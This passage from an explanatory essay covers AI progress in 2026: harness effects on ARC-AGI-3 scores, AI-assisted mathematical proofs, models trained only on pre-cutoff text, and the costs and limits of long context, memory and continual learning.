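| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer one rule from examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer several interacting rules | 24% (competition, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% |

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games, whose format Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do, or how to win. It might press "left", see a block of blue cells move, and guess that the block is the player. It then has to find out what walls, switches and exits look like in this game, and whether they work the same way on the next level.

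The score depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as whether it succeeds. ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed on a first attempt by the number the agent needed, and squares the result. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it earns 25% for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that later levels carry more weight. If the weights for a six-level game run from 1 to 6, an agent that earns full credit on the first level and completes no others scores 1/21, or about 5%.

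A low score can therefore mean that a player solved the games slowly or couldn't solve them. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score only 48%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC Prize's private games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called a "scandalous figure" for a model that was otherwise so capable.

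### One model, four scores

OpenAI was also puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed ARC Prize's testing software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

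OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the earlier reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Other teams got much better results with the same weights. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that requires the agent to attach a prediction to each batch of actions, so every move is also an experiment. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan.

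| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with reasoning kept and old context summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema's figure is somewhat inflated, because when it scored below 80% on a game, the team replayed the game at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even without the replays, the differences are far too large to be due to luck.

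In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they are open to every customer and testers report them along with the cost. By that standard OpenAI's score counts, while those of NVIDIA and Schema probably don't. The headline's comparison is still doubtful, because Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the hidden games, which seem harder than the public ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on the hidden set and 13.3% on the public set.

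### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the hidden games. The standard harness now let a model carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. OpenAI's adapter preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, with the cost of the whole test:

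| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning per turn raised Astra's score and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", and concludes that the scaffolding contributed more to the score than the reasoning did.

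The opposite reading is that Astra could play the games all along, but the standard harness prevented it. The adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier work, and nobody would test whether a person can learn a game by wiping their memory after each move. This reading seems right for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which had no way to save its plans.

It is less convincing for Astra, because the standard harness did allow notes by September. An agent that writes good notes should lose little when its private reasoning disappears, and knowing what to write down is part of learning a game. Models also differ in this skill. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard-harness ranking with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with its adapter. It would be odd for the model with the perfect adapter score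 to come second if the standard harness were only a handicap.

The 96.7% result also complicates OpenAI's explanation. It was achieved with reasoning effort set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of the game may therefore matter more than preserved reasoning.

Whichever reading is right, the weights improved a great deal between July and September. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, although ARC Prize had changed what a model could carry forward. With reasoning kept and history summarised, Sol scored 38.3% (on the easier public games) and Astra 99.9%. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses, as Constantin says. ARC Prize also noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Astra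 did this without being told, whereas in July Schema's designers had to tell a model to do something very similar.

Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games. According to a comment on Hacker News, Chollet wrote in February that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2, and he expected the test to last about a year. It lasted a little over five months after its launch. If developers trained on hundreds of invented grid games, the test games had new rules but a familiar format, and Astra learned each one faster than it would have learned an unfamiliar kind of task.

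Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end, and ARC Prize accepts that most of the world isn't like that.

### What the competition entries ran on

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entries have no internet connection, so they can't call GPT-6 or Claude. An ARC-AGI-3 entry gets nine hours on a single graphics processor. These limits make the competition a better test of what small systems can do than the leaderboard is.

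Faisal reports the final results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed the target of 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that contest went unclaimed.

The well-documented ARC-AGI-3 entries used pretrained language models. At the halfway stage in June, ARC Prize (2026) gave its top three awards to one system built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and two built on Google's Gemma 4. Gemma is a transformer, and recent Qwen models mix attention with cheaper recurrent layers. Tufa Labs' June entry, "The Duck", let Qwen write and run Python while it played. The team said that hand-made tools had hurt performance, and that its gains came from better base models and from showing the model pictures of the board. This slightly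 supports *The Bitter Lesson* and counts against the idea that performance comes mostly from clever harnesses.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the higher-scoring entries in detail. The system fit a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model onto the competition's hardware and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of the model wrote programs and tested them on the examples. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent kept files listing the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, although one ARC-AGI-3 submission switched after six hours to weights from earlier reinforcement learning. The method is close to the program search that Chollet has long recommended, except that a language model does the searching.

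Other entrants tried to do without internet text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone for an hour and a half. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* used no neural network. Its program searches for short combinations of operations that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning network, the program reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

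Systems trained without internet text can solve some of the puzzles using very little compute, but they score far below the entries that start from a language model. Pretraining on text seems to help even with puzzles that contain no words, perhaps because it teaches the model to write programs.

### Points one unit apart

Unlike a new ARC puzzle, whose designer knows the answer, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer that a model could have copied.

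In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at distance 1. The grid does better if we shrink it until points that were 5 apart are 1 apart. A point can reach others at distance 5 by moving 5 along a row or column, or 3 one way and 4 the other, which gives 12 neighbours in all. Choosing √65 instead of 5 gives 16. With ever larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows like

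$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total eventually falls below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can do essentially better, and most specialists believed him.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. It found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

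The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The grid has many equal distances because primes such as 5 split into factors in this number system: 5 = (2+i)(2−i). The model replaced the grid by using larger number systems in which many more small primes split. It used a 1960s theorem about towers of such systems to get infinitely many of them. Number theorists knew the theorem well, but nobody had used it to beat Erdős's grid in this way.

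The result is arguably a new combination of known ideas, as is much of human mathematics, but the combination went against what experts expected. It is hard to see how matching surface patterns would produce it, since most of the relevant text says or assumes that the conjecture is true. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner rather than a system built for mathematics. People posed the question and checked the result.

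### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

OpenAI used far more machinery on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The second term on the left describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate a swirl into a smaller space. The viscosity term smooths the swirl out. One of the Millennium Prize problems is, in effect, to determine whether concentration can ever overcome smoothing to the point that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

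A rough calculation shows why this was so hard. For a swirl of size ℓ and speed U, the concentrating term is about U²/ℓ and the smoothing term is about νU/ℓ², so concentration can keep up with smoothing only if U grows at least as fast as 1/ℓ as the swirl shrinks. The swirl's energy is about U²ℓ³, which shrinks in proportion to ℓ when U grows like 1/ℓ. Conservation of energy, the most obvious limit on a fluid, therefore doesn't rule out infinite speed, and mathematicians had no other limit strong enough to settle the question.

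On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that infinite speeds can occur under a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent.

This many agents are useful only if something can pick out their correct results. Suppose 10,000 agents each attempt one step of a proof and ten succeed. A referee who spent a day on each attempt would need 27 years to check them all. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated rules, can reject the failures automatically, and other agents can build on the steps that pass. The finished Navier–Stokes proof has also passed such a checker.

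How much of the method the agents found themselves is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. The dispute matters for novelty because carrying out someone else's plan is easier than finding one, but the proof itself was new on either account.

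In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge worked closely with AI to produce a proof for the case with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis that month while working with Claude. In these cases, experts in the field chose the problem and took part throughout, so the proofs are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

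### Adding to a human technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a more modest case. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another fractional solution, with x = 129/100, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent starting points required to produce the curve's fractional solutions in this way. Every fractional solution on this curve comes from the first, so its rank is 1.

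In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by searching a large family of high-rank curves for members with extra solutions. The record rose to 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026. These searches used the technique Elkies pioneered, and they did not settle whether the rank has any limit.

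Here AI extended an existing method instead of finding a new one, and that may be the more common case. The famous proofs are the successes that laboratories announce. Nobody publishes a list of the open problems on which 10,000 agents found nothing, so the success rate on open problems is unknown. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but these have known answers.

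### Models that stop at a cut-off year

Hassabis has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on text from before about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. If it could, earlier text would have been enough for the model to make a later discovery without having read the answer.

Researchers have built small models trained only on text from before a cutoff year. Ranke-4B, which Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced in December 2025, has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions whose training text stops at different years from 1913 to 1946. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. None of that text describes a modern programming language, yet talkie could write a few very simple Python programs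 after seeing examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

That is real generalisation, but it is small and far short of discovering relativity. Talkie used less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-3, so we can infer little from its failure to make great discoveries about what a larger model could do. Making it much larger would be difficult because the supply of old text is limited. A success would also be hard to interpret, because later information can get into the training. Some scanned books carry the wrong dates or contain later editors' introductions, and talkie turned out to have learned about some events after 1930. Developers may also use a modern model to help with post-training, which can introduce later ideas.

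Testing models on open problems avoids most of these difficulties, since a proof found in September 2026 can't have been in text collected before then. But solving one can't show whether a model could make a conceptual leap like Einstein's, because mathematicians have already stated the problem and the rules for judging an answer.

### Forecasts that failed and doubts that remain

The flat line on ARC-AGI-2 and the "scandalous" score on ARC-AGI-3 were accurate, but they soon proved to be poor predictors of later results. The results in mathematics are stronger evidence against the sceptics, because they contradict the claim that a system built on predicting human text can, in principle, only rearrange answers people have already written. They also contradict Sutton's claim that generative AI can't make real discoveries, at least in mathematics.

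Doubts also remain about whether these systems have general intelligence. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for ARC-AGI-3, said before anyone had beaten the test that beating it would not mean general intelligence had arrived (quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*). When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September that it had arrived, Gary Marcus correctly replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (reported in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

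Chollet's complaint about efficiency also remains at least partly valid. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but it had practiced an unknown amount beforehand. Its best run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize calculates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game.

ARC Prize (2025) said in December 2025 that AI still needed new ideas to reach general intelligence. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will target what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require a new idea as well as skilled use of existing ones. It isn't obvious how to grade such a test. The unit distance proof, for example, might pass or fail depending on whether bringing a theorem from one field into another counts as invention. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis is a clearer example of what is missing. A mathematician working with Claude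 proved it in 2026, but in 1859 Riemann had to see that the distribution of the primes depends on where a certain function equals zero, when nobody had asked him to look there.

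## Long inputs, memory and learning after training

A game in ARC-AGI-3 is short enough for software to keep supplying a model with most of its earlier observations and reasoning, but a job can last for years. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, so anything it learns on the job has to fit in its context window or stored notes. Researchers disagree about whether a context window and notes can replace the kind of learning an employee does.

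### What a longer input costs

In full attention, the network compares the query at each position with the keys of all earlier positions. An input of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so an input a thousand times longer takes a million times as many.

The extra computation for attention hardly matters on short inputs, because the rest of the network does a fixed and larger amount of work for every token. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, attention needs more computation than the rest of the network only once a token has about 53,000 others before it. After a million tokens, it needs 19 times as much.

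Longer inputs also take up memory. The software stores every token's keys and values so that the network doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. For one token, Llama 3.1 70B stores

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

For each word, the model stores 8 pairs of a key and a value in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. A word that takes five bytes in a text file can therefore take a third of a megabyte in the model's memory.

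| Tokens | Comparisons per attention operation | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 million | 0.7 gigabytes |
| 128,000 | 8 billion | 42 gigabytes |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 328 gigabytes |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 328 terabytes |

With a million tokens of context, one user's keys and values need more than twice as much memory as the model's weights. According to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that a billion-token context window would not be affordable without a new architecture.

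### Sparse and linear attention

Sparse attention saves computation by skipping most comparisons between tokens. In the simplest kind, each position attends only to a window of recent tokens, such as the last 4,000. Information from older tokens can reach it only through the positions in between, moving at most one window per layer.

DeepSeek's V3.2 (2025) uses a small scoring network to rank all the earlier tokens, then applies full attention to only the top 2,048. The network still scores every pair of positions, but each score takes little compute. It could leave out something important. For example, a clause on page 3 of a contract may look irrelevant until the model reaches an exception on page 200.

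Linear attention drops the softmax function, which lets the network merge all past keys and values into one table of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{T}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t^{T} q_t$$

Here k, v and q are the key, value and query at position t. Computation grows in proportion to the input's length, and memory stays fixed. But the network adds each new key-value pair on top of the old ones. Keys of 128 numbers can point in only 128 directions at right angles to each other, so after that many pairs the values start to mix. Like a state-space model, the network can't go back to the original text to separate them.

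Hybrid models keep some full-attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025), like Qwen3-Next, has one for every three linear-attention layers. Moonshot reported that it stores up to 75% fewer keys and values than a full-attention model and generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Hybrids make longer inputs more practical, but their full-attention layers still need a million times as many comparisons when the input is a thousand times longer.

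### From 2,000 tokens to a million

| Model | Year | Advertised window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 (32,768 in a larger version) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1 million, later 2 million |

In early 2026, several companies advertised context windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Growth has slowed since 2024. Patel raised this with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and said people notice models getting worse when the window is very full. Amodei answered that nothing prevents longer windows from working. He said developers have to train on longer inputs and find enough memory for the stored keys and values, and he considers both engineering problems. He suggested that a model may get worse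 if its developer trains it on short inputs and then sells it with a long window.

Training on longer inputs doesn't always help. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance stopped improving or began to fall once the training window was about 15 to 32 times as long as the average test input. For tasks of 1,000 tokens, that would be a window of 15,000 to 32,000 tokens. The paper describes the relationship as approximate, but it suggests that training for very long inputs may make a model worse on short ones.

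### How much of the window is usable

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model's advertised context length is only a limit on how much input it accepts. A model may accept a million tokens and find a fact anywhere among them, yet fail to reason over an input a tenth as long.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, was an early demonstration that a model can use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long input. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo questions along with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model was right 76% of the time when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it came tenth, which was slightly below the 56% it scored with no documents.

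The following year, Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published RULER, a set of tests in which models had to find several hidden items, follow chains of variables and identify the most frequent words. Developers had claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens for all 17 models tested, but only about half did well at that length.

The best models have since mastered this kind of search. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated, unlike OOLONG, a test that asks for totals over a long document, such as how many of a thousand messages belong to one category. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still used evidence near the middle of the input least, even when inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading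 models did well on simple questions about 128,000-token inputs, but their scores fell sharply on harder questions at the same length.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, compared three abilities in 30 models, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens:

- Recall means finding a fact that the input contains.
- State tracking means working out the result of many changes, such as where a ball ends up after someone has swapped the cups, or what a file contains after a series of edits.
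- Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many observations, such as a chess player's next move from a record of past games.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading models tested were close to perfect at recall, but on three of the six state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a naive guess. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80%. The fall in pattern learning is particularly striking because longer inputs contain more observations, which should make the pattern easier to find. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, found that the answer matched the last number in two examples, used that as the rule and ignored the other examples.

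The test's restrictions make the state-tracking results look worse than they need to. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. If each swap takes 12 tokens to describe, an input of 128,000 tokens contains more than 10,000 swaps, which leaves about one and a half tokens of reasoning for each. One Qwen model was still listing swaps when it ran out of tokens at number 817. Doubling the limit didn't help, but even 32,000 tokens would be too few to write a row for every swap. With a Python interpreter, a model could track the cups perfectly. The test is therefore a better guide to what a model can absorb by reading than to what an agent can do. Absorbing information by reading matters most for lessons that no program can extract, such as an employer's taste.

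### Learning from the input

A model can learn from examples in its context window. In a 2022 experiment, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of inputs and outputs, each list produced by a different random linear function. Given a list from a function it had never seen, the transformer predicted the next output about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Its weights didn't change as it did this, so it had learned during training how to infer a new linear function from examples.

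In 2024, Google reported a more practical case involving Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web, too little for a model to have learned it in pretraining. Researchers put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it did worse than the person when translating from Kalamang.

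Amodei compares this to a weaker, shorter-lived form of learning on the job, and says a million tokens can hold days of such learning. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, six months of full-time work comes to about 20 million tokens. Processing them would take 400 times as many comparisons between tokens as processing a million. Llama 3.1 70B would also need 6.6 terabytes to store the keys and values for one worker.

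An employee doesn't remember every word of the past six months. If most of those words are redundant, a much smaller memory might be enough, as long as it keeps the right things.

### Retrieval, summaries and notes

Retrieval is the oldest substitute for a longer context window. Software turns each stored passage into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and puts them into the window. This works well for questions such as "What did the client say about the budget?" but less well when a lesson is spread over 50 small corrections, none of which states it.

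Summarising earlier messages, which developers call compaction, keeps the gist but loses detail. OpenAI prefers it to deleting the oldest messages, partly because a nearly full window can slightly impair a model's performance. Patel said that when he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it would often undo an improvement that had taken them a long time to work out, because the summary recorded the change but not the reason for it.

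An agent can also decide what to write down. How well this works depends on the model's judgement, which seems to be improving. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that being able to keep notes in files helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire. But notes can still leave out a lot. On ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with notes it chose to keep than with its reasoning preserved.

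A model can process a long document by calling itself on parts of the text. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang and colleagues stored the input outside the model's context window and let the model write code to search it, split it and send pieces to fresh copies of itself. On one OOLONG test of about 132,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini used this way scored more than twice as high as the larger GPT-5 reading the whole input at once. *You don't need long context* (2026) also distinguishes a long input from a long context, since a harness can let a model read a huge input selectively.

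Splitting also saves computation, because a hundred pieces of 10,000 tokens take a hundredth as many comparisons as one input of a million. However, no copy compares page 3 with page 900, so a contradiction between them can be found only if the copies that read those pages both include the relevant sentence in their output.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

The alternative is to change the weights after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989.

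A network with two weights is enough to show it. Its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a network with two weights answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the input (x₁, x₂). It has learned to answer 1 to (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. It then trains on a new fact, that the answer to (1, 0) is 2. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network gets the new fact right but answers 2.5 to the old question. Weights of 2 and −1 would give both answers correctly, but nothing in the new training data pushes w₂ towards −1. Training that alternated between the two facts would have found those weights.

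Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that models pretrained further on new web text, with 5% old data mixed in, did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the data. This is a good way to update a model every few months, but it requires access to the old data and a large training run.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, so a company could keep a separate one for every customer. *Transformer* compares the addition to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that no practical number of notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

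In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it used for any one token. When they taught it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The methods taught the model the new facts about equally well, but had very different effects on an older test of factual questions:

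| Training method | Fall in the old test score |
|---|---|
| Update all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Update selected memory slots | 11% |

This is the clearest of these results, but it concerns small models and separate facts. Learning a skill may require changing weights that old skills also use.

Test-time training changes some of the model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter network that attended only to recent tokens but kept training to predict the input as it read. Its loss improved with longer inputs as much as a full-attention transformer's, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the full-attention transformer at finding a specific item hidden in the input, because the weights hold a compressed version of the text.

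Google has worked towards networks whose parts learn at different speeds. Its Titans design (2024) adds a small memory network that updates itself whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning (2025) extends this to a series of parts, some changing quickly and others changing slowly to preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way with 1.3 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 15.1 on Wikipedia text, against 18.5 for a transformer of the same size. It also averaged 57% on a set of mostly common-sense tests, against 52% for the transformer.

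Those scores measure ordinary language modelling, so they don't show that HOPE could learn a job. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the work's lead author, told an investor who asked that he doubted it was enough for continual learning. In October 2026, Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni's *The sleep framework*, from Google Research, proposed a separate "sleep" phase for absorbing new facts. It still described released models as largely static.

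Rich Sutton is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units. The published evidence for the method mainly concerns a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that this happens in ordinary networks and that continual backprop prevents it, but a network that can still learn can also still forget what it knew.

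Even with a perfect method for learning after training, some users could teach a model to behave badly if it changed whenever they gave it feedback. The computer scientist Yejin Choi noted in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer apply once the model had changed.

### Patel's argument

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is the best-known statement of the problem. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, choose clips and draft essays for his podcast. These were short tasks with text as input and output, and he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might start at the same level but would notice what worked and get better. The models improved during a session after he rewrote a few of their paragraphs, but lost all of that improvement when the session ended.

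He compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes. One student tries once and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he still maintained that models can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only write notes from session to session.

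The saxophone comparison fits notes better than long context windows, because a model that can see all of its earlier attempts and corrections is more like the same student coming back the next day. Playing the saxophone also requires trained muscles, whereas much of an editor's knowledge can be put into words. But Patel is right that good editors often can't say why one clip works better than another, so a summary can't include their reasons.

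Companies pay for training environments like the ones Ng describes. In December, Patel (2025) added that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. That doesn't quite follow, because doctors learn on the job too and still go to medical school. Teaching a common skill once and copying it to every instance of a model may be cheaper than having each instance learn it separately.

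### The reply that current methods are enough

Amodei told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning together might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain. His main evidence was programming, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context window and starts work. He said that Anthropic's customers rarely complained that the model hadn't been at the company for a year.

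Patel answered with the strong objection that programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer needs, in the code itself, and that few other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that a model able to use a computer well could collect the missing material by watching old episodes, reading audience comments and asking the staff questions. He expected models to match an editor with six months' experience in one to three years. He also thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within one or two years. Patel had estimated in December that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

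Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. Every copy of the model can use the same instructions, whereas each new employee has to learn it from scratch.

Regular retraining closes part of the gap too. A developer that releases a new model every few months can include recent events and lessons from the old model's mistakes. But all customers share the new model's weights, so retraining is a poor way to teach it one editor's preferences, and the editor would have to wait months for a correction. A separate LoRA adapter for each customer would fit Patel's example better, but getting it to absorb corrections for years without forgetting the early ones is still an unsolved problem.

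### What agents showed in 2026

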